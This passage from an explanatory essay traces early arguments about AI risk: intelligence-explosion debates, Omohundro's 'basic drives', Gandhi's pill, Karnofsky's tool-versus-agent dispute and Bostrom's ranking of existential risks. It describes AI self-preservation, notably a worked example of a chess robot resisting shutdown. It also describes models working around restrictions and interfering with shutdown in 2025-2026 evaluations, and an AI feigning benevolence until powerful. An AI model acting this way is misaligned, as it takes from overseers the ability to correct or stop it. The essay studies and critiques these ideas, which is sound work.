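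The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which the chairs chose partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In a short interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. One of the panel's three groups had looked at these questions, while the others dealt with nearer-term problems, such as criminal uses of AI and legal liability for its mistakes.

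Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons for the scepticism. They recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but did not give that rationale. The closest they came to an argument was to remark, when comparing AI with the fast-moving genetics of 1975, that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. They also reported that some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely the various kinds were. The panel as a whole favoured more research on ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. A 2012 book on the singularity reprinted the document, still as an *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

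The shared judgement of so many leading researchers is some evidence against a sudden rise, since they knew better than most people how hard AI had proved to be. Without their reasons, though, nobody can tell whether they thought that self-improvement would stall, that it would be slow, or only that general AI was too far away to worry about. *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides by the panel's co-chair, Selman, suggests the last of these. He recalled that members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. About five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Better perception is a reason to expect general AI sooner, but it is little evidence of what happens once an AI can improve itself.

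### McDermott's theorem

Philosophers took up the argument in 2010, when David Chalmers published a long paper on it in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. He used "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI above that level, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as a human is beyond a mouse. He argued that getting from AI to AI+ takes only an "extendible method", a way of building AI that people or machines can easily improve. The journal later printed 26 responses. By Chalmers's count, seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, but only three of those engaged with his argument in detail.

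The AI researcher Drew McDermott based an objection on computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The title of his short note (2012) begins *Theorem (informal statement)* and then states that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. A typical hard case is deciding whether a van can visit every town on a list within a given distance.

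Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute agreed that P and NP are probably different but denied that this mattered. McDermott's formal definition required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every problem of a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, with the size growing at each step. They argued that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program far outperform people, who cannot reliably solve such problems either. A delivery company, for example, needs only a better route than its competitors, even if a shorter one exists. Muehlhauser reported that he sent this reply to McDermott, who agreed with it.

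Complexity theory shows why a much faster computer can sometimes solve only slightly larger problems. If each extra town doubles the time needed to find the best route, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more towns in the same time. An AI whose improvements all depended on exhaustive searches of this kind would soon get stuck. This result does not show whether intelligence depends on such searches or on finding ways around them.

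McDermott also made the simpler objection that a series of ever smaller improvements can go on for ever and still approach a limit, as happens when *k* is below 1. In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to the responses, Chalmers pointed out that he had defined each step as having at least a certain minimum size. He recognised that this definition did not guarantee that such steps exist. He wrote that the whole argument might depend on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses had concentrated on this thesis.

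A teacher in one of his audiences had shown how much depends on that thesis. If people trained a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, the superteacher could train an even better one, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how much any pupil can learn. Supporters of the intelligence explosion can answer that an AI is not limited by a fixed brain, but they still need evidence that better designers produce proportionally better designs.

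### Returns on thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky addressed the missing evidence in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, which let it think more. He called the gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and wanted researchers to describe it with curves, much as economists do for other investments. He set out three broad possibilities using *k*, a symbol borrowed from nuclear reactor physics, for the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers.

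| Scenario | Value of *k* | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Well below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more work | Millions of AIs as able as von Neumann achieve little more than one, and people are cheaper to employ |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially, and one AI matters little beside billions of people | Growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react |
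| Explosion | Well above 1, counting only fast returns | Human ancestors became much more able without exponentially more natural selection | One AI improves its software, acquires more computers and soon designs its own technology |

Self-improvement would fizzle if, for example, an AI's gain were the base-10 logarithm of the work it invested. A million units of work would bring a gain of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units would raise the gain only to about 6.000003. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion scenario roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account of his view.

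The condition about fast returns comes from a detail of Fermi's reactor. About 0.6% of the neutrons from splitting uranium appear only after a delay. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished improvements an AI can make at once, such as rewriting its software, from those that must wait for someone to build a chip factory. Only the first kind could produce a rise too fast for people to follow.

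Yudkowsky hoped that each side would write down its curves and state which historical facts would prove them wrong. He argued that researchers should look for the causes of past growth, because a trend may fail once its causes change. But he offered this method tentatively, and his own case for an explosion was still informal. It relied mainly on human evolution, while the case for combustion relied on the world economy. Both sides could fit curves that matched the past and differed only for self-improving AI, for which there were no data.

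Even a large value of *k* could not have settled the argument with Hanson, because a whole industry might get high returns on its thinking as easily as a single project. Yudkowsky therefore had to treat the question of whether an explosion would be local or widespread separately. However, the report replaced a dispute about whose concepts to trust with a question that measurements might one day answer, and later work on AI-assisted research has tried to measure such returns.

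### Ideas that get harder to find

More than a decade after the debate, the philosopher Thorstad examined the proportionality thesis that Chalmers had wanted people to discuss, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers had supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person but helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

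Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, much as fishing in a pond gets slower once the fish that bite easily are gone. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad argues that putting AIs to work on such problems would not help in the long run, because easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

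These figures are strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but they do not show that self-improvement must slow down. The chip industry kept its steady pace by adding researchers, and an AI that improves itself may in effect do the same. Thorstad acknowledges that many models predicting very fast growth include diminishing returns. His examples show that the shortage of ideas can be severe, but by the growth equation, progress would still accelerate unless the shortage outweighed the gain from extra AI researchers.

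Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Any part of a program that is hard to speed up limits the whole, just as waiting for experiments limits even a very fast thinker. Improving hardware involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a serious problem for the idea of a rise through many orders of magnitude, but less so for the argument about danger, since Ord thinks a tenfold speed-up could be enough to cause trouble.

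Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in ability. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains. As with Ord's example of chess ratings, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Thorstad replies that anyone who prefers a different scale should produce one on which ability has grown exponentially, and explain why growth on that scale would give an AI such great power. The early texts did not meet this reasonable demand.

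Thorstad also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will last. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. The population that year is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at around eleven billion by 2100. One model in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly has an AI's intelligence double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and become infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers claims like this extraordinary and thinks they deserve little belief without equally strong evidence.

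Bostrom gave several reasons to expect such growth, and Thorstad finds some of them plausible but far too weak. For instance, an AI might improve by reading the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has not become superintelligent. The comparison is not quite fair, because no single person can read and remember the whole library. Still, an AI that knows everything in the library is a long way from one that can keep improving itself through many more rounds.

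Thorstad rejects a very strong hypothesis, that growth will keep accelerating until AIs are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He allows that the shortage of ideas may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Nearly everything he says is consistent with a short burst of growth followed by a long slowdown. How reassuring this is depends on how far past human ability an AI must get before it becomes dangerous.

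## Why would the result be dangerous and not just powerful?

A very capable AI could do enormous good as easily as enormous harm, so speed and power alone do not make it dangerous. The argument also depends on a reason to think that the AI's goals would conflict with human survival. Yudkowsky once assumed that a superintelligence would be good by default, but he later changed his mind. He, Bostrom and Omohundro each gave reasons to expect trouble even from an AI whose makers meant well.

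### From ability to motive

In the draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that what a superintelligence would do depends on its motives as well as its abilities. He called the common mistake of predicting its actions from its abilities alone the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". In his example, someone points out that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky applied this to fears as well as hopes. An AI that could wipe out humanity or develop life-saving medicines would not necessarily do either.

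People tend to guess an AI's motives by imagining themselves in its place. This works well with other people, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason for the similarity. If an organ needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about 1 person in 1,024 has all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex organs only from genes that almost everyone shares, which is why people in every known culture feel joy, anger and fear.

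An AI would inherit none of this. Yudkowsky compared assuming otherwise to the mistake on old science fiction magazine covers, which showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if the aliens shared human tastes. Advanced aliens could redesign themselves to like soft human skin, but aliens that like hard shells would have no reason to want to. Similarly, a superintelligence that doesn't care about people would have no reason to redesign itself to care about them.

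Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot, and wrote that two AIs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. This variety is a good reason not to assume an AI would have human-like goals, but it does not show how likely bad goals are, because nobody will pick a mind at random. Most arrangements of steel girders would not hold up a lorry, yet engineers build safe bridges by choosing designs they understand. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison, and he warned against predicting what "AIs" in general would want. He thought researchers had to find one particular design that they had good reason to expect would behave well, and that they were nowhere near understanding minds as well as engineers understand bridges.

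An AI that learns from people may also start with goals much closer to human ones than a random mind would have. In a blog post on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about kindness and fairness, but a model can learn what people mean by kindness without having kindness as a goal.

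### Two ways to get the goals wrong

Yudkowsky divided the mistakes an AI's developers might make into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it does not help anyone. His example was a programmer who builds an AI to implement a favourite political system, expecting the system to make people happy. If that expectation is wrong, the AI keeps implementing the system anyway, because the programmer gave it that goal rather than the goal of making people happy.

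In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its makers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classified every test photo correctly, then did no better than chance when the Army tried it. The photos with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

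He saw the same danger in a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and to treat that happiness as their reward. A weak AI could get its reward only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent one might get more by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Its makers would see good behaviour throughout development, and it would fail only when it was too powerful for them to correct.

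In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one kind of neural network. Hibbard had also replaced his earlier proposal with a version in which people's agreement would correct the AI's idea of happiness. Such corrections would catch many errors, as long as people could still judge the results and the AI did not learn to manipulate them into showing agreement.

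Yudkowsky argued that even a superintelligence that knew what its makers had meant might not do it, because it would act on the goal in its program. Its makers would have to give it the goal of doing what they meant, and they could get that wrong too. If they defined success as their own satisfaction with the program, the AI might alter their brains to make them satisfied. Language models have since become good at working out what people mean, so such a goal may be easier to describe than it looked in 2006, but a developer still has to make the model follow it.

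The best-known early example comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom described the error as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal, meaning that the machine treats the answer as the only thing that matters, when the person wanted it as one small part of a good life.

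The machine needs so much matter for computing power, which makes it more likely to find the answer, or more certain that the answer is right. A machine that stopped once it was 99% sure would have much less reason to take the planets. The example therefore depends on the machine having a goal with no limit and no other goal to weigh against it. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), described later versions in which an AI sets out to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, or to make as many paperclips as possible. It considered these particular outcomes unlikely but thought they illustrated a real way a modest-sounding goal could go wrong.

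### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro generalized such examples in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), arguing that AIs with very different goals would adopt many of the same subgoals. He called these subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word does not imply that the AI has feelings.

At the conference in March 2008, he explained the idea using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The table is based on the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

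| Subgoal | How it serves a chess robot |
|---|---|
| Improve its own program | A better method helps in every later game |
| Understand itself and state its goal clearly | It can rewrite itself without changing the goal by accident |
| Make consistent choices | It does not waste resources |
| Keep its goal | A future version with another goal would play less chess |
| Stay switched on | A robot that is off plays no chess |
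| Acquire space, time, energy and matter | It can play more games, or play them better |

To illustrate the step about consistent choices, Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If that person pays $100 for each move to a preferred city, a full circuit costs $300 and ends where it began. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though it gave each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky had used the same calculation in his plan for outracing nanotechnology.

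Omohundro thought competition would push people and animals towards this ideal only where rivals were already exploiting their mistakes. A self-improving AI could look for all its inconsistencies in advance and remove them.

Some invented numbers show how the rule leads to resistance. Suppose that the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, that it would win 1,000 more games if it stayed on, and that its operators are about to switch it off. If resisting has a 10% chance of success, it is worth 100 games on average, while giving in is worth none, so the robot resists even though it will probably fail. Its makers could prevent this by making any resistance count as a loss of 200 games. But a safeguard that works on a weak AI can fail on a stronger one with the same goal. If the robot improved until it could win 10,000 more games by staying on, resisting would be worth 1,000 − 200 =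 800 games, and it would resist again.

Omohundro thought other barriers would fail for a similar reason. He said a powerful AI with something to gain from rewriting itself would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". If its makers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build another program to do the work.

Omohundro also considered that an AI might meet its goal without doing the intended task. If a game-playing robot's goal is to raise the number in its internal record of wins, it can change the number and stop playing. His remedy was to define the goal in terms of real games. GiveWell later listed this kind of behavior among the reasons a badly designed AI might never threaten anyone, since a machine that adjusts its own score may do little else.

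### What the drives assume

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued for self-protection by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, although adults in his audiences had stood up and angrily disagreed. The inference is simple, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether its premises hold.

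The robot must have a goal that concerns the outside world, and it must be able to recognize that its off switch affects that goal. An ordinary chess program meets neither condition. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that such a program's goal means nothing beyond the moves it searches, so extra computing power would never lead it to protect its power supply. The objection is correct for a program like Deep Blue, and Omohundro's example is misleading if readers picture one. But the objection does not apply to an AI that plans actions in the physical world, where the off switch is another object that affects the result.

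The robot must also benefit from having more resources. Many tasks have a natural end, and an AI whose goal is to play one game by six o'clock has little use for a second power station. And the robot must be strong enough to get more by stealing from people than by cooperating with them. A weak AI that depends on people for electricity and repairs would usually do better to cooperate.

The theorem does not specify what the utility measures. An AI that gives the highest utility to obeying its operators can be perfectly consistent, and it will switch itself off when they ask. Consistency makes an AI pursue its goals efficiently, whatever they are, so the prediction of harm also depends on the belief that most goals people might actually give an AI would reward gaining power.

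*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim. More recent philosophy has mostly addressed the strong one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea that power helps with a wide range of goals has some truth, but may be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options cannot always be clearly ranked by power. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that attempts to prove mathematically that AIs will tend to seek power do not establish the version of that claim that the argument for extinction risk needs.

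### Indifference and Gandhi's pill

The Institute feared even an AI with no ill will because it thought such an AI would still try to acquire resources. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested in 2010 that superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky had written in his earlier chapter that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can use your atoms for something else.

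An indifferent AI might still leave people alone if they were not worth the trouble. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a later post, replies that the biosphere itself contains a lot of energy. That gives an AI a reason to use living things, but a weak one if it can get far more energy from sunlight. The greater danger to people is what an AI might do to collect that sunlight, such as covering the land with machinery. But even slight concern for people might then be enough to save them, because a very powerful AI would lose little by leaving them a small part of the Earth.

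Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI clever enough to rewrite itself would still keep a foolish goal, because it would judge any proposed change by the goal it already had. Their example was Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill, he will refuse it, because he foresees murders and his current values oppose them. Similarly, an AI that wanted to make tiny smiling faces would refuse to be changed into one that cared about people, because it would foresee making fewer faces.

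Gandhi's refusal protects a good goal, and the Institute's plan for Friendly AI depended on an AI doing the same. Once an AI wanted to be Friendly, it would work to stay that way, and nobody would have to restrain it by force. But an AI with a bad goal would also protect that goal, making it permanent, so Yudkowsky thought the goal had to be right before the AI became powerful.

The Gandhi example also assumes that he knows what the pill does, whereas an AI could misjudge a change to its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI might have to make a million such changes in sequence without a single catastrophic mistake. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goal, the chance of damaging it at least once would be about 63%. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could avoid this by proving its changes correct, as engineers do for computer chips, since a machine-checked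 proof is as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten. Without such proofs, a self-modifying AI might accidentally lose its goal, whether good or bad, but an accident would be unlikely to turn a bad goal into a good one.

Omohundro found a few exceptions in which an AI would deliberately change its goal. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an AI might gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge, because rivals who could see that desire would be afraid to attack it. A larger uncertainty is whether an AI has any goal as definite as Gandhi's refusal to kill. People hold vague and conflicting values and sometimes choose experiences that they know will change them. An AI that learned its behaviour from examples might have equally unsettled values, which would make it easier to correct but harder to trust.

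### Why there may be no second attempt

People make most technologies safe by fixing them after they fail. Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. If researchers had a 30% chance of getting an AI's goals right on each attempt, ten attempts would give them a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with only 30% for a single attempt.

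If an AI improved slowly, people might have several attempts at getting it right, but in a hard takeoff it could pass within weeks through the levels at which they could still correct it. Yudkowsky wrote that someone had to get Friendly AI right "on the first try", before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He told researchers not to rely on watching an AI against its will, rewriting it, or controlling a button that gives it rewards, because these methods would all fail once the AI was more capable than the researchers.

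He imagined such an AI designing proteins, getting laboratories to make them, and using them to build molecular machines within about a week. He presented this as only one imaginable route, and warned that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Aaronson had a similar reaction to the 2025 book, in which an AI releases self-copying nanotechnology. He wrote that a large part of him still felt there must be practical bottlenecks that nobody had fully taken into account.

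Even if an AI gained power slowly, people might not be able to tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that an unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it became powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it could achieve its goals. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of safety. Earlier versions would probably be clumsier at deception and get caught, but how much warning that gave people would depend on how quickly later versions became skilful.

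### Goertzel's request for an argument

In his 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea", Goertzel pieced together the argument he had failed to find in the Institute's writings. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
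4. Unless it started from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff would very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that disaster would probably follow if all four premises were true. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they have taken many forms and changed throughout history. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after AI had gradually reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was, and he expected the odds to depend on features of the AI that researchers had yet to identify.

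Goertzel's main complaint was that showing that something frightening is possible "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". If an argument has three steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. A smaller chance of extinction would still justify research on the danger, but some of the Institute's supporters went much further and told him that building general AI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everyone.

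Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce such a proof. It would depend on current physics, which might change, and on an exact definition of "Friendliness", which nobody had. He proposed building early general AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment. People could then decide, with far better knowledge, whether to continue or pause. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse such systems, and he thought delaying AI would mean losing lives it might have saved.

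The Institute objected, as in the smiling-face example, that a robot butler may behave well because it is weak. Experiments on weak AIs could still teach researchers a great deal about how goals form and fail, which theory alone had not done. The plan is reasonable if ability rises gradually enough for people to stop and think between experiments, but reckless otherwise. Goertzel was confident in it largely because he doubted that there would be a hard takeoff.

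### Karnofsky's tool without goals

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, questioned whether a general AI had to have goals at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Institute. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the user doesn't like it, the program has no reason to trick the user into taking it. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself:

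- **Tool:** calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, then explain the result to a person.
- **Agent:** calculate which action would do most to raise that quantity, then take the action.

Karnofsky expected programmers to be able to build a general AI as a tool, since they can usually separate the calculation from the action. Such a tool would be very useful and much safer than an agent, and it could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the Institute had assumed a general AI would be an agent. He noted that Omohundro's paper included this assumption in its definition of AI, as a system with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

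Karnofsky was in one respect more pessimistic than the Institute. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if it launched a superintelligent agent, even after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for the agent's safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought that the Institute was steering people towards the more dangerous design by concentrating on Friendly agents.

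Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Institute, read a draft and acknowledged that the Institute had not answered the point about tools in clear writing. Yudkowsky replied at length later that year. He argued that "explain the result to a person" hides most of the difficulty. A program that chooses explanations to make people's beliefs accurate might tell a patient that death is certain, and the prediction could come true because the patient gave up on life. He added that people couldn't check many of the answers. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and no one could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would work.

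He also denied that most software only gives advice. Factory robots move parts themselves instead of suggesting movements to a worker, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve each order. Karnofsky had anticipated a related point, that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Institute's safety theory, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

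Both were partly right. The first widely used chatbots mostly produced text for people to read, as Karnofsky's view would suggest. Companies then connected similar models to web browsers, email and program code, because an AI that finishes a job saves more work than one that describes how to do it. A tool AI is therefore possible, but it stays safe only as long as people are willing to do the last step themselves. In its 2015 review, GiveWell still thought that tools might come before agents, but judged the risk from agents plausible enough to prepare for.

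### Models that work around restrictions

Now that AI models act as agents, researchers can look for the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, models sometimes worked around restrictions that kept them from finishing a task, when they should have stopped or asked for help. In some staged tests, they also interfered with attempts to shut them down. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and it did not require malice or a wish to live. These results support the weak form of Omohundro's thesis and are evidence against the idea that an AI will respect a barrier just because its makers put it there.

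The evaluations are much weaker evidence for the strong form. Developers train models by rewarding them for finishing tasks, so a model may have learned to push past obstacles as a habit, without any plan to gain power. Some tests gave models conflicting instructions or put them in situations that encouraged misbehaviour, and the results varied widely with the model and the wording. Getting around a restriction to finish one job also doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal, or that it would protect that goal while rewriting itself. Good results call for the same caution, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

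## How was AI ranked beside nuclear war and asteroid impact in the 2000s?

No AI in the 2000s was capable enough to test for this risk, so anyone who put AI on a list of global dangers was comparing a hypothetical machine with asteroids, which have hit the Earth many times, and with nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union had built by the tens of thousands. The best-known comparison of this kind in this community was Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks.

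### Six categories of risk and four kinds of disaster

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). A risk can be personal, local or global in scope, and endurable or terminal in intensity. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons is global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Existential risks are global and terminal.

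Bostrom treated probability as a separate dimension, so a disaster could belong in the worst category however unlikely it was. He defined probability as the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because there had been some concern that it would ignite the atmosphere, which people did not yet know was physically impossible. On this view AI can be a risk without any record of past disasters. Anything else that nobody has ruled out can be one too, so where a risk ranks matters more than whether it is listed.

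He divided existential disasters into four classes, borrowing some of the names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

- In a bang, an accident or an act of destruction wipes out intelligent life fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives.
- In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
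- In a whimper, a posthuman society arises and gradually loses almost everything of value.

Three of these definitions depend on the hope of a posthuman future. Someone without that hope would not share Bostrom's view that a permanent halt in technology would be a disaster comparable to extinction.

A superintelligence with bad goals appears on both Bostrom's list of bangs and his list of shrieks. In the shriek, it takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. Another shriek begins with a human mind copied into a computer, which improves itself until nobody can compete with it. In a third, a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world. Bostrom thought the shrieks had substantial probability, but he never combined his four lists into one ranking. AI's place among the bangs therefore understates its importance in the paper.

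### The eleven bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction.

| Rank | Disaster | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Self-copying machines seemed easier to build than a defence against them |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | The United States and Russia still had huge arsenals |
| 3 | Someone shuts down the computer simulation we live in | A philosophical argument about future computing power |
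| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | An argument about mistaken goals |
| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | Researchers had accidentally made a mousepox virus with 100% mortality |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Careful engineering could prevent most accidents |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | New discoveries may bring new dangers |
| 8 | Physics disaster | Particle experiments might have unknown effects |
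| 9 | Natural disease | Travel and city life help diseases spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Past impacts left physical traces, but large ones are very rare |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming might feed on itself, as it may have done on Venus |

He offered the order as "a basis for further discussion" and gave no probability for any item, so a reader cannot tell whether he thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as superintelligence to end humanity or only slightly more likely. He knew that the risk of our living in a simulation that gets shut down would look frivolous next to nuclear war, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until someone had refuted the argument for it. He ranked it above an engineered virus, and that order depends heavily on one philosopher's judgement.

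Nanotechnology's place at the top of the list looks less convincing now, because the machines Bostrom described have still not appeared. His case for it was much like his case for AI, since both concerned a machine that nobody had built and that people might be unable to stop. The absence of these machines does not prove his estimate wrong, because he was thinking about a century or more and a real danger may never materialise. But it is a reason for caution about the other items supported only by argument.

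The ranking also depends on whether one measures the chance of extinction or the expected number of deaths. The chance that a disaster causes extinction is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then killing everyone, while an AI takeover has a 1% chance of happening and a 50% chance of then killing everyone. The risk of extinction is 0.2% from nuclear war and 0.5% from AI. But if a typical nuclear war would kill a billion people, the expected death toll in a world of six billion is about 200 million from nuclear war and 30 million from AI. Someone who counts only people now alive would therefore rank nuclear war first, while someone who cares mostly about future generations would rank AI first.

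Bostrom had a better argument for ranking asteroids near the bottom of the list of risks. Humans have survived natural disasters for hundreds of thousands of years. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion. Humans have no such record of surviving new technologies. Bostrom cautioned that people can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived, so their survival so far may be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

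### Craters, near misses and arguments

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which contains Yudkowsky's chapter, explained that scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids by studying the craters left by past impacts and by surveying existing asteroids with telescopes. A NASA-funded project called Spaceguard aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre by the end of 2008. Each asteroid it showed to be harmless lowered the estimated risk, although the asteroids themselves had not changed. Bostrom and Cirkovic compared this to a cave that might have a lion in it. It is sensible to stay out until someone has looked, even if the cave turns out to be empty.

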